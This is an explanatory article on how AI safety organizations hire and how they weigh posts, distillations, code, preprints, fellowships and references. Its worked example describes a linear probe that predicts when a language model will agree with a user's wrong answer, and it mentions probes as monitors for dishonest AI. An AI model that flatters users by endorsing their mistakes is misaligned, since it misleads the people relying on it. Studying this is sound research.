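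Other employers don't bring up published work. In a 2026 hiring post, Google DeepMind's safety team asks for a CV and a short note on why the applicant would be a good fit and why they want to join. The team looks for initiative, teamwork and a belief that very capable AI might come soon and pose extreme risks. It finds that belief hard to judge from a CV, so it asks applicants whose previous jobs don't show it to explain their change of direction in the note. Redwood Research asks for a deep interest in AI safety, good communication and, for technical jobs, experience with machine learning and software engineering. Apollo Research wants researchers who thrive on fast cycles of experiments.

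These employers may still consider public portfolios, even though they don't mention them. Marius Hobbhahn, who made the case for the candidate with the three-month project, runs Apollo. But the omission does suggest that they seldom require applicants to have a portfolio. As of October 2025, the Alignment Research Center, a small group that works on theory, was explicitly open to people with no research record, although most of its successful candidates had a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science.

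### What employers say and whom they hire

Job advertisements give employers' stated preferences, which may differ from the preferences their hiring choices reveal. Employers have a reason to make advertisements sound welcoming. METR says in its 2025 advertisement that it would rather review a larger pool of applications than miss a promising person. An employer that wants many applicants will list several ways to qualify, even if nearly everyone it hires qualified in the same way.

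There is little evidence about whom employers actually choose, but AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counts the jobs they advertise. On 17 June 2026, eight AI safety organizations, excluding the large AI companies, were advertising 69 jobs. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, meaning that the title contained a word such as "junior" or "fellow" or the description asked for no more than two years' experience.

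These numbers fit Teichman's account of employers who can't supervise beginners, but they are harder to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' encouraging claim that people often just need initiative and a willingness to learn. However, an advertisement for a senior engineer doesn't show who got the job, and many jobs, especially senior ones, go to people in an employer's network without being advertised.

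None of the employers quoted here gives figures with its advice on how applicants with and without published work fared.

### Researchers, engineers and policy staff

Employers differ partly because the jobs differ. The UK AISI advertisement separates research scientists from research engineers. Scientists propose and design experiments, analyse the results and write them up. They need research taste and the ability to find flaws in other people's safety claims. Engineers build the systems that let the team run experiments quickly. The institute lists strong open-source contributions as a useful signal for engineers, but not for scientists. An experiment would therefore support an application for the scientist role, and a tool that other researchers use would support one for the engineer role.

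For some engineering jobs, public work shows little of what employers need. MATS Research distinguishes doing safety research at the leading AI companies from putting the results into products. The product work includes reducing harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can practise that outside the companies, which mostly fill these jobs from their own engineering staff. The engineer's six years in web development might count for more in these jobs than both her posts.

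Teichman's interviewees also found that technical candidates lacked certain skills, such as navigating a large codebase and coordinating with other teams. A repository with one author can't demonstrate either. The report suggests giving fellows this experience through a shared codebase, where they would submit pull requests (proposed changes that others review before accepting). An outsider can get similar experience by contributing to a large open-source project, as Bloom did with TransformerLens. The leaders who spoke to 80,000 Hours also recommended working at a start-up to gain engineering experience.

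In policy work, the most valuable experience comes from inside government. According to MATS Research, many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make rules, and they can't learn much of this by reading. MATS Research considers a placement with a congressional office, a think tank or an agency far more valuable than a solo policy project. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty.

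Some policy jobs also have requirements that no portfolio can meet. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, notes that government posts may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy. Many jobs are tied to Washington or Brussels. The review found little recent public information about what governance organizations want, and its author was least certain about this area.

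Published writing can still demonstrate part of a policy job. Policy staff spend much of their time explaining technical matters to non-experts in memos and briefings, and the policy lead in the BlueDot profiles has a record of doing this well. A clear public memo on a current bill would demonstrate that skill, though not the ability to persuade an official who disagreed.

### When publishing matters and when references do

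The advice to publish and the preference for references apply to different stages of getting a job. 80,000 Hours asked leaders how people could prepare for a job. MATS Research asked how employers choose candidates, and found that they rely most on references from people who have seen the candidate work. The engineer can publish a post this month, but she can't get a reference from a respected alignment researcher until she has worked with one.

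A good project can set an applicant apart at the first screen, when the reader has hundreds of applicants to consider and few of them have worked with anyone the reader trusts. By the end, only a few candidates remain and most have done decent work. The employer then wants to know things like how much help a candidate had or what she did when she got stuck, which a former mentor can describe but a finished project usually doesn't show.

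The earlier arithmetic shows how the two kinds of evidence can add up. There, a strong project raised the estimated chance that an applicant was able from 10% to about 53%. Suppose the project gets her into a fellowship, and that mentors there strongly endorse 60% of able fellows and 5% of the others. If her mentor endorses her, the odds of 50 to 45 rise twelvefold:

(50 × 0.60) / (50 × 0.60 + 45 × 0.05) = 30 / 32.25 ≈ 0.93

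If the endorsement instead comes from a professor who praises 95% of able students and 90% of the rest, the estimate rises only from 53% to 54%. Both results assume that the referee has seen something beyond the project.

A portfolio may therefore be most useful for winning a fellowship, which then provides the reference. Teichman likewise says fellowships are important in hiring because they let people observe a candidate for months. Some employers run their own for this purpose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team planned an eight-week fellowship for 2026, with one week for choosing a project and seven for working on it, and MIRI described finding full-time staff as one of the fellowship's main goals. Redwood Research sends people who want a fellowship to MATS or to Astra, a similar programme. UK AISI considers mentorship through a programme such as MATS a useful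 signal for its scientists, but doesn't require it.

Employers disagree about how long they need to observe a candidate. Some told MATS Research that a three-month project was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Others wanted a four-week trial purely for hiring, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

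*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from its author's unpublished research. Reviewers who read thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and the paper warns that promising applicants may be rejected more or less at random.

The same review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. If most of them leave with a mentor's endorsement, employers will have to look at who the mentor is and what they wrote. To help with this, Teichman's report proposes a standard evaluation in which every mentor would assess a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence.

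METR offers an alternative to the fellowship. It judges candidates for its researcher jobs mainly through work tests, and usually adds an in-person trial, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. The trial typically lasts about two days, and METR promises to pay candidates for tests and trials, subject to visa rules, according to its *Careers* page. METR can therefore judge a stranger's work directly instead of relying on someone else's opinion. A portfolio might still help the engineer get as far as the work test.

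In 2025 METR also paid outsiders to create tasks for testing AI models, and people who did especially well could be considered for a full-time job. For a self-taught researcher, this offer combined the two kinds of evidence, because METR had asked for the work and saw the result.

Publishing helps least for someone who already works in the field. If three respected researchers have supervised a candidate and recommend her, an employer will learn little more from her blog. But a blog may be the only reason anyone looks at an application from an engineer who knows nobody in the field.

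### Taste and judgement

Employers also expect AI tools to change what they look for. In late 2025, some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build entire features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones. They noticed the AI's bad designs and told it what to fix, while juniors tended to accept tangled code that somebody then had to rewrite.

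Teichman concluded that automation may raise the standard for people. The organizations he spoke to expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior staff for technical tasks. They also expected research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable.

The report describes this change in terms of two types of researcher. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established research programme, and most employers still wanted them in late 2025. Connectors create new lines of research. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. A reader asked how well the predictions in a similar 2024 report had held up. MATS Research replied that it had not formally checked, and that AI companies still wanted Iterators, but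 preferably ones with extremely good taste.

Some employers now look for skill with AI agents. Google DeepMind allows coding agents in all engineering interviews for its safety team and expects most candidates who don't use them to fail. It mainly wants to know how productive someone will be with a strong agent. UK AISI requires its scientists and engineers to be able to direct AI agents and check the quality of what the agents produce.

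An employer with these priorities will learn more from the engineer's reasons for choosing that experiment, or from a note about a mistake she caught in code an AI tool wrote for her, than from the fact that her code runs.

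## What does a forum post, a distillation, a code repository or a preprint each show?

No single piece of work shows employers every ability. A carefully argued forum post shows little about whether its author can write working code, and a tidy repository may contain an experiment that wasn't worth running. The time required also varies, from a weekend for a short post to many months for a conference paper.

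### Research posts

In a research post, the author reports her own experiment or argument. A reader can judge whether the question was worth asking and whether the conclusion follows from the results. On LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, the reader can also see how the author responds to objections. Suppose a commenter suggests a simpler explanation for her result. If she runs the missing comparison to test it and adds a note that half the effect has disappeared, an employer learns how she takes criticism, which is hard to learn from a CV.

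Neel Nanda writes that he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, and poorly of people who pretend their results are better than they are.

A reader usually can't tell where a post's research question came from. Nanda advises beginners who haven't developed research taste to get a question from a mentor or make a small extension to an existing paper. This is sensible for learning, but it makes a good question in someone's first post weak evidence of taste. The reader also doesn't know how many other experiments the author tried, or whether the code did what she describes. She can fill some of these gaps with a sentence or two on where the idea came from, how long the work took and what she abandoned.

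Nanda recommends that beginners spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each and treat publication as optional at that stage. A first good post might therefore take a month of work, most of it unpublished.

Posts suit employers who read the forums and hire for judgement. For example, a blog post helped the research lead at Timaeus get the job, and Joseph Bloom's team at UK AISI accepts posts as part of a research record. An employer hiring an engineer will also want to see code.

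### Distillations

A distillation shows whether its author understands a difficult piece of research and can explain it. Experts can check it for mistakes, and beginners can report whether they now follow the argument. It needs to satisfy both groups, because beginners may not notice errors and experts may not notice what is hard to follow. Writing one takes time but no computing power.

The main limit of a distillation is that its author started from someone else's result. She may be unable to design an experiment or to notice when one has gone wrong. The line between distillation and original research isn't perfectly sharp, since someone who works through a paper to explain it may find an error in it, and that is original research.

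The best-known case for this work is *Research Debt* (2017), by Chris Olah and Shan Carter. They argued that a field falls into debt when its researchers publish ideas without digesting them, because every later reader then has to do the work of understanding that the author skipped. The cost grows with the size of the field. In a group of N people who all need to follow each other's ideas, each person spends

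a + b(N − 1)

where a is the effort of explaining one's own idea and b is the effort of understanding one other person's. Say a is 10 hours and b is 2. In a group of 50, each person spends 108 hours. If everyone spent 20 hours explaining and this cut the reading time to 1 hour, the total would fall to 69. In a group of five, the same change would raise the total from 18 hours to 24, so careful explanation pays off only with enough readers.

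Olah and Carter thought a good explanation could take as much effort and insight as the original discovery. They wrote that many people wanted to do this work but had no career path, few places to learn and little recognition from other researchers. They hoped that Distill, an online journal of interactive explanations, would help. It ran from 2016 to 2021 and, according to Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, offered $10,000 prizes.

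When Distill stopped publishing, its editors wrote that they no longer believed publication in a journal made much difference to how seriously institutions took such work (Distill, 2021). More open-minded institutions valued a good article wherever it appeared, and conservative ones didn't change their minds. The editors thought the main obstacle was the amount of work and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required. They had spent more than 50 hours each on some early articles by other people. For the engineer, this suggests that an employer who would value a good explanation in a journal would probably value it on her own blog too.

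John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* (2022) applied the argument to alignment. He wrote that many alignment researchers explain their ideas badly, and that explaining takes time away from even those who do it well. He published one of his own posts about two months after working out the rough mathematics, and still thought the explanation wasn't very good. He distinguished independent distillers, who explain published work, from adjunct distillers, who work alongside a researcher or small team and regularly write up their thinking. Both need to be able to invent examples and find the intuitive idea behind a piece of mathematics.

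Wentworth expected it to be easy to start as an independent distiller, because a newcomer could pick some research, explain it, and show the result to a funder. A newcomer could also distil a researcher's public work before asking to join them. His example of an adjunct distiller was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas from Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth believed Xu did this to move into research later, and expected others to do the same.

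Later in 2022, an effective altruism group at UC Berkeley ran a contest inspired by the post. It received 48 entries from students at 26 universities, and two judges scored each one on qualities such as depth of understanding, clarity and originality. Both judges rated 19 entries above average. The winner, Adam Khoja, had explained one of Wentworth's own research programmes. After asking Wentworth for feedback, the organizer reported that Khoja was at about the right level for MATS. People also asked for the winners' details so they could invite them to events. The distillations helped others find promising students, although the judges had sorted the entries first.

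One reader who came across distillations without any such sorting was less enthusiastic. In a later comment under *Call For Distillers*, they wrote that some of the new work was great but much of it was mediocre, and that the word "distillation" in a title now put them off. They thought this was because people naturally write distillations while they are learning, so most of the writers weren't yet skilled. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, more of the weaker candidates had a distillation to show, so an employer could learn less from seeing one.

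Another critic argued that hardly anyone knows how to reliably write good explanations, so encouragement and prize money would mostly produce mediocre ones. Wentworth broadly agreed, and said his post had not addressed the main bottleneck. He added that great explainers should be unusually easy to spot, because their work is visible and even non-experts can judge much of it. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) considers how new interfaces and technologies could help readers understand research. Language models can now explain a paper on request, which further lowers the value of an average distillation.

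An excellent distillation can still help the engineer approach the researcher whose work she explained, apply for a course, or get a job that involves writing for non-experts. A research employer will also want to see something else.

### Code repositories

A repository lets a reader check how the author writes code and whether that code produces the reported results. In practice, an interviewer with fifteen minutes can check this only if it takes little work.

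A reviewer starts with the README, the file that GitHub displays on the project's front page. Its first lines should give the main claim, the number that supports it, and the figure that shows it. If the README begins with installation instructions, the reviewer may never learn what the project was for.

He then installs the code. A repository needs to list the exact software versions, model and dataset the author used, because an update to any of them can change the result or stop the code from running. Next, he runs one command that redraws the main figure. Rerunning the whole experiment might take hours on an expensive processor, so the engineer can save the raw results and provide a quick command that draws the figure from them, plus a slow one that reruns the experiment. Results can vary slightly between machines, and she should say how much variation to expect.

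Tests are short programs that check whether parts of the code behave correctly. One test might confirm that no example appears in both the training data and the test data. Another might shuffle the correct answers and confirm that the method's accuracy drops to the level of guessing. Tests like these show the interviewer which mistakes the engineer thought of.

Finally, he looks at the change history. A series of small commits, or saved changes, lets him follow the work, including the mistakes. Nanda warns that a language model's internal activity on the first token of a prompt is often abnormal and should be left out. A commit in which the engineer corrects her numbers after discovering this is better evidence than a single upload called "final version".

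A figure that the code reproduces every time can still be wrong if the data are flawed or the experiment doesn't test the claim. The interviewer also can't be sure who wrote the code. Nanda notes that most companies set a much higher engineering standard than independent research requires, because their researchers share a large codebase. Tidying up a two-week project might take a day or two, which is little time for someone applying for an engineering job.

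Some repositories contain replications, in which the author tries to reproduce a published result. The reader knows what the answer should be, so he can quickly see whether she succeeded, but he learns little about how she chooses questions. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said that when he was reviewing internship applicants at CHAI, an academic alignment centre, a post by Matthew Rahtz on reproducing a reinforcement learning paper was easily enough for an interview and most of the way to an offer. Shah said it would have earned an interview at DeepMind too. He said this before coding agents could do much of a replication themselves.

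An original project reveals more about taste but takes longer to assess, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. It may also repeat earlier work by accident, which Nanda calls a common mistake in interpretability, though he doesn't object to deliberate replication.

A merged contribution to someone else's library shows that a maintainer has read the change and accepted it. The review discussion may also show how the contributor responds to criticism. In 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that the major AI safety labs would want to interview anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a major machine learning library. AI tools have since made such pull requests easier to write, though maintainers still have to accept them.

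Of the 20 hiring managers interviewed for *The Open Source Resume*, 17 wanted to see problem solving, 14 initiative and 13 teamwork. One manager asked for ten solved issues of different kinds, at least one of medium difficulty or harder. To show teamwork, a student might need two pull requests in which she acted on critical feedback, and two cases where someone else accepted her feedback. Building this record would take months, longer than either of the other two kinds of code. Few alignment employers have described their expectations in such detail.

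### How recruiters read GitHub profiles

Most recruiters spend less time on code than our interviewer does. In 2013 Jennifer Marlow and Laura Dabbish published an interview study of managers and developers who used GitHub in hiring. The interviewees trusted a GitHub profile more than a list of skills on a résumé because a third party had recorded the activity. They also said they cared about the kind of contributions a candidate made and how the candidate dealt with others. But according to the account of the study in *Visual Resume* (Kuttal, Chen and colleagues, 2021), in most cases they looked at neither and relied on the total amount of activity.

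The interviewees used a project's reputation as a substitute for the quality of the candidate's code because checking the code took so much effort. To find one person's code in a large project, a recruiter had to open the project, scroll through everyone's commits looking for a username, and click on each one. To read the discussion of a change, they first had to find the right pull request. The engineer's new repository shows neither years of commitment nor work on a high-status project, the two things that made profiles most reliable as signals, according to a summary of the same study in *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023).

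Kuttal and colleagues built a tool to reduce this effort. It summarizes a programmer's activity on GitHub and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and lets an employer compare candidates and click through to the details. When nine people from industry tried an early version, all of them formed an impression from the summary and then looked at the actual contributions. One complained that activity was "meaningless without quality", and the researchers added measures such as whether a project had accepted the candidate's changes. This small test is weak evidence about real hiring, but the contrast with the earlier interviews suggests that employers will read details when they can reach them easily.

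Capiluppi, Serebrenik and Singer similarly hoped that employers could use combined records of online contributions to assess people who had no degree or were changing careers. Such records leave out a lot, because only about a fifth of GitHub code contributions go to public repositories, according to Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck.

All of this research concerns software jobs. An alignment researcher choosing one fellow to supervise for three months has more reason to read the code than a recruiter with hundreds of applicants has. The engineer can help both by linking directly to the figure, file or pull request she wants them to see.

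### Preprints and workshop papers

Nanda considers a paper on arXiv much more "legible" than a blog post, meaning more people can recognize what it is and assess it. A recruiter who has never heard of LessWrong knows what a paper is, and a researcher knows where to find its method and limitations. The author also has to explain how her result relates to earlier work, which shows whether she knows the field. Nanda thinks turning a good post into a preprint takes little extra effort, and that newcomers tend to overestimate the standard they need to reach.

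The format doesn't make the result correct. Nanda warns readers not to rely on a famous co-author either, and says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false.

An engineer without an affiliation first needs an endorsement to post a preprint on arXiv. Most machine learning papers go into the category cs.LG, so her endorser must have already published several papers in that area. When she starts her submission, arXiv gives her a code to send to the person she is asking. A mentor is the obvious choice, followed by an author of the paper she built on, who has a reason to be interested. If a co-author can already submit to the category, that person can upload the paper without her needing an endorsement. Since an endorser doesn't have to check the results, an employer can infer from an unknown author's preprint only that she found one established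 researcher willing to help.

A workshop is a smaller event, usually part of a major machine learning conference, where people present short or unfinished papers. Reviewers read each submission, so acceptance means that people with no stake in the project thought it worth discussing. The standard is much lower than for the main conference. Many workshops are "non-archival", meaning the author can later submit the same work to a conference. Even if the reviewers reject the paper, the author gets comments from people who know the subject, which self-taught researchers often have trouble getting.

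Conference acceptance is a stronger but noisy credential. Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which found that a second committee would have rejected half of the papers chosen for special attention. A conference paper also takes much more work, and Nanda recommends writing it with someone who knows the academic conventions. He believes that interpretability researchers care less about peer review than people in most academic fields do.

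Papers matter most for research scientist jobs that require a scientific record, such as those on Anthropic's interpretability team, and for doctoral applications. For an engineering job, the extra weeks a paper takes would usually be better spent writing code.

### One project in three forms

Suppose the engineer takes two weeks off work to study why language models sometimes agree with a user who is wrong. She wants to know whether a model's internal activity before it replies predicts whether it will agree. She writes quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and keeps 300 where a small model agrees and 300 where it corrects the user. She then trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's internal activity, on 400 of the questions and tests it on the other 200. It predicts the model's behaviour correctly for 162 of them, or 81%, compared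 with about half for guessing.

She spends the last three days writing a post. A commenter asks whether the probe is only detecting how obscure a question is, since the model may give in more easily on subjects it knows little about. She trains a second classifier using only the topic and length of each question, and it gets 144 right, or 72%. She changes her headline from the probe's 31-percentage-point lead over guessing to its 9-point lead over this simpler classifier. The post shows readers why she chose the question and that she will weaken a claim when the evidence requires it.

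The repository takes her two more evenings. An interviewer can run one command and reproduce both the 81% and the 72%. The change history shows that the probe scored 86% until a test showed that some questions appeared in both the training and the test data. From this he can see that she checks her own code, which he couldn't have learned from the post unless she had mentioned the error there.

The short paper takes another week, mostly because she decides to try a second model. On that model, the probe gets 150 questions right and the simple classifier gets 146, a difference that could easily be chance. While writing about related work, she finds an earlier paper that used a similar probe for a different purpose. Her claim is now narrower than the one in her post: the method worked on one model and may not work on another. The paper shows an employer that she can relate her result to earlier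 work and test how far it extends.

The post, repository and paper all record the same project, so she should present them together.

### On a CV and in an email

Anthropic wants to see an applicant's best public work at the top of the résumé. A link alone isn't enough there, because a recruiter may not click on it. The engineer could write one entry that gives the question, the result and the time it took, followed by links to the post, code and paper: "Can we tell in advance when a model will agree with a wrong answer? A probe was right 81% of the time, against 72% for a simple baseline, but the advantage nearly disappeared on a second model. I did this alone in three weeks." Someone who reads only that entry still learns what she found and that she reports unfavorable results.

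Recruiters may also look at her GitHub profile. Those interviewed for *Investigating the Online Recruitment and Selection Journey of Novice Software Engineers* (2024) recommended updating a profile regularly so that it reflects the candidate's current skills, and one warned against too many graphics or animations. When GitHub introduced achievement badges, one user quoted in *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* worried that an employer unfamiliar with the feature might get a bad impression. GitHub lets users choose which repositories appear first, so the engineer should put the probe above her old websites.

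Readers of joint work need to know who did what. Olah and Carter ended their essay with a note that Olah was the main writer and Carter the illustrator. A candidate can do the same on a CV by writing, "I designed the experiment and wrote the code; my mentor proposed the question." Help from people who aren't listed as authors can matter just as much. Distill's editors sometimes did so much for an article that its authors offered to make them co-authors. A candidate who had that much help, or substantial help from AI tools, should say so, because an interviewer may ask her to defend a choice she didn't make, and her referees may describe the work differently.

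A cold email gives the engineer less space than a CV. Nanda gets many cold emails and finds that a lot aren't very effective. The research lead at Timaeus suggests working on a small open problem that matches a researcher's interests, then writing to that researcher to discuss the results and ask for feedback, and thinks that doing this at all would put someone well above the average job candidate. The engineer could write to an author of the earlier paper on probes, say in two sentences that hers beat the baseline on one model but not on another, link to the figure with both results, and ask whether the author has seen the same thing.

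## How do readers tell good work from a large amount of work?

An employer can count the engineer's posts in seconds but needs much longer to judge whether one of them is right. Several people who select or supervise researchers have published their criteria, and they generally value one convincing project more than a long list of projects.

### What experienced readers look for

Neel Nanda, who had supervised more than 30 papers by MATS fellows by 2025, gives the most detailed criteria. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), he advises researchers to reduce a project to one to three specific claims, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. The wording of each claim should match its evidence. One trustworthy example is enough to show that something can happen, but a claim that it is common needs evidence from many settings.

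A good experiment gives different results depending on which explanation is true. When Nanda reads a bold claim, he assumes it is false and looks for holes. If he finds one that the researchers haven't checked, he generally moves on. If they have already ruled it out, he may become very interested.

Nanda also wants to see a baseline, a simpler method that the new one has to beat, and he wants the researcher to have put as much care into it as into her own method. If a method has several parts, she should remove them one at a time to see which ones matter. His example is RMU, a technique for making a model forget things. Its inventors believed it worked by using a meaningful direction in the model's internal activity, but later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well.

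Nanda recommends guarding against cherry-picking, which means showing only the examples that look best, by including some randomly chosen examples and recording which results came before the researcher settled on her claim and which came after. A correct prediction is more impressive than an explanation invented afterwards, though it can still mislead. Nanda once predicted which algorithm a small network would use, and the main evidence seemed to confirm it, but follow-up work found that the network used a related but different algorithm.

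Results can also be due to luck. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. Nanda cites a study of 103 attempts to repeat psychology findings. Of the findings with p-values of 0.005 or less, 74% held up, compared with 28% of those with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. He thinks readers of exploratory work should doubt any result with a p-value above 0.001.

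Finally, he wants the write-up to discuss its limitations at length and to have a summary that makes sense on its own. He estimates that readers as a group spend about as much time on the abstract as on everything other than the abstract, introduction and figures.

Nanda uses similar criteria to choose fellows for his own MATS stream. In 2025 he asked each applicant to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem and to send him a write-up, with two more hours allowed for the summary. His ideal application teaches him something new by stating a hypothesis and giving the evidence for and against it. Because of the time limit, applicants can't win a place by doing far more work than everyone else. They may submit earlier research instead, but he holds it to a higher standard.

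Nanda calls his own assessments very noisy. MATS leaves him out of its stream-by-stream analyses because he runs a parallel selection process, so those analyses can't show whether his criteria work better than other mentors'.

A researcher who has reviewed applications to MATS and to internships at CHAI similarly suggests giving most of the space to the best projects, but warns that other mentors may disagree. This reviewer expects to spend only a few minutes on an application at first, and assumes that applicants oversell the projects on their CVs unless there is code to look at. One clearly impressive project can help an application a lot. If an applicant lists seven projects, the reviewer will probably look closely at only one or two. If the reviewer picked two at random, the best project would have a 29% chance of being among them.

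Some abilities are barely visible in a write-up. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* gives high-level direction a 10% weight in its list of what a supervisor looks for in researchers. This includes spotting great project ideas, as well as noticing when a project has gone off track and calling a meeting to fix it. In *how to win a best paper award*, Carlini puts much more weight on choosing problems, and calls good taste in problems the most important skill for high-impact research. The two may differ because a junior member of a supervised project, unlike a researcher working alone, can rely on someone else's choice of problem.

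No project will satisfy every criterion, and counting flaws can mislead a reader as much as counting papers. *The hard part isn't noticing when papers are bad* points out that all papers contain questionable choices if a reader looks hard enough, and that what matters is whether the flaws threaten the main claims.

### How a linear probe works

The engineer's experiment on models that agree with a user's mistakes can illustrate these criteria. She used a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in interpretability. Nanda considers linear probes highly competitive for monitoring AI systems with little compute, for example to detect users trying to make biological weapons.

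As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. The engineer records the list at one layer just before the model replies. Her probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here the x's are the model's numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. If the score is above zero, the probe predicts that the model will agree with the user. Suppose there are only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −2, and b is zero. The score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.1, so the probe predicts agreement.

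She trains the probe with a program that adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model, until the predictions fit 400 questions for which she already knows what the model did. Even a small model may produce 768 numbers at each layer, and with more weights than questions, the probe can usually fit all 400 perfectly, even if she assigns the answers at random. Only its score on new questions shows whether it can predict what the model does, which is why the duplicate questions in her first version mattered.

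A probe's high score on new questions shows that the model's activity contains information about the coming reply, but the model may not use that information. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activity in the direction the probe found and see whether the replies change.

### Two write-ups of the same experiment

The following summaries are invented. In the first, the engineer makes the most of her early result:

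> Language models internally represent when they are about to flatter a user. We trained a probe on a model's internal activity, and it predicted with 86% accuracy, far above chance, whether the model would go along with a user's mistake. In the three conversations below, the probe detects the model doing this. Our method could lead to detecting dishonest AI in real time.

She wrote the second after correcting the duplicates and doing some more work:

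> A linear probe can predict when one small model will accept a user's wrong answer, and it does this slightly better than predictions based on the question's topic and length. On 200 test questions, the probe was right 81% of the time, compared with 72% for topic and length. I then committed to this claim and wrote 600 new questions, on which the figures were 80% and 72%. On a second model, the probe had no clear advantage. I haven't tested whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Twenty randomly chosen questions, including some the probe got wrong, are at the end.

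A reader can draw very different conclusions from them:

| Possible conclusion | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer can train a probe | Yes | Yes |
| The model's activity helps to predict its reply | Probably, but by an unknown amount | Yes, on this model |
| The probe detects more than topic and length | Unknown | Yes, on this model |
| The method works on other models | Implied but untested | No clear advantage on the one she tried |
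| The model "knows" it is flattering the user | Claimed but untested | Untested, as she states |
| The probe would work in ordinary conversations | Implied but untested | Unknown, since she used only quiz questions |

She added the 600 new questions because the probe's original lead could have been luck. Suppose the probe and the simpler classifier disagreed on 50 of the first 200 questions, and the probe was right on 34 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.5% of the time, which is more often than Nanda would accept. On the new questions they disagreed 156 times, and the probe was right 102 times. Luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 0.1% of the time. She had also settled on her claim beforehand, so she couldn't have chosen it to fit the new data.

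The weak version is only slightly shorter and sounds more important. A recruiter who skims titles might prefer it, but an interpretability researcher would probably quickly ask about the baseline.

Negative results are harder to interpret. If the probe had failed completely, the reader would have to decide whether the idea was wrong or the engineer had made a mistake. Nanda notes that it is hard to learn much from a failed project without evidence that the researcher was competent. A newcomer can supply some of that evidence by showing that the same code works on a problem with a known answer.

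### Stars, commits, karma and papers

The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

Any GitHub user can star a repository, either to bookmark it or to show appreciation. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the site's activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. The first was accounts that had starred one repository and done almost nothing else. The second was groups of accounts that had repeatedly starred the same repositories within short periods, as they would if a seller controlled them all and had promised to deliver the stars by a certain date.

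Real users sometimes behave in these ways too, so the researchers ignored repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars, the smallest number sellers often offer. They filtered the results further because fake accounts seem to star popular repositories as camouflage. This left 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that appeared to have run campaigns to get them, with a sharp increase in 2024.

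The researchers tested the method on a confirmed malware campaign, and it detected 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. Up to 90% of the repositories and accounts they flagged had since disappeared from GitHub, 16 times the usual rate. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware, and many of the rest promoted AI or blockchain projects. Earlier research reported that some programmers faked their profiles to look better to employers. The method would miss someone who bought 40 stars for a job application, because its threshold is 50.

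Even genuine GitHub stars are only moderately related to how much people use the software. Hao He and colleagues found that bought stars attracted real attention for less than two months and later became a liability.

Commits are even easier to inflate, because a programmer can split one change into ten commits. At Apache, counts had no relation to wages. Counts did help programmers after GitHub's 2016 change, but those programmers had done the work before they could display it, so they had little reason to pad it.

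On LessWrong, a post's karma is the total of readers' votes, with established members' votes counting for more. Karma shows that people liked a post, so a short essay on a widely debated subject can easily get more of it than a technical experiment that few people can follow. Joseph Bloom's early interpretability posts weren't especially popular.

A researcher who attended the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts was concerned that many recent fellows had thought little about the dangers of AI, and that MATS chose people mainly for their academic records, coding and machine learning experience. They suggested adding a measure like LessWrong karma but harder to "Goodhart", which means to raise a number without improving what it is supposed to measure. They didn't say how to calculate the measure. They also proposed a test, taken without internet access or AI, with questions such as why training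 might lead a system to seek power. One critic replied that people could easily prepare for those questions, and that someone can build good research tools without believing AI threatens human survival.

A count of papers doesn't show how much of each one the candidate wrote or how much the papers overlap. Nanda suggests asking how well a reader could predict the result of one experiment from another. If an engineer ran the same probe on five similar sets of quiz questions and wrote a post about each, a reader could guess most of the results after reading the first post. One post about the probe and one accepted change to a widely used library would show more of what she can do.

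Counting outputs also favours people who follow research trends. In 2025 Nanda criticized a run of papers, including some of his own, that made small improvements to sparse autoencoders or tried them on yet another task. He thought the field had learned something from the early papers but not from most of the later ones.

### Counts and human judgement at MATS

MATS has compared a simple count with human judgement. For its tenth cohort, a language model read each applicant's résumé and sorted their skills and topics into three levels: Familiar, Applied and Expert. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* used the same kind of sorting for fellows in the eighth and ninth cohorts and counted the items at each level. It compared these three counts with four scores that human reviewers had given the same people, for research independence, publication record, technical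 execution and motivation to work on AI safety. The outcome measure was the average of the mentors' ratings during the programme.

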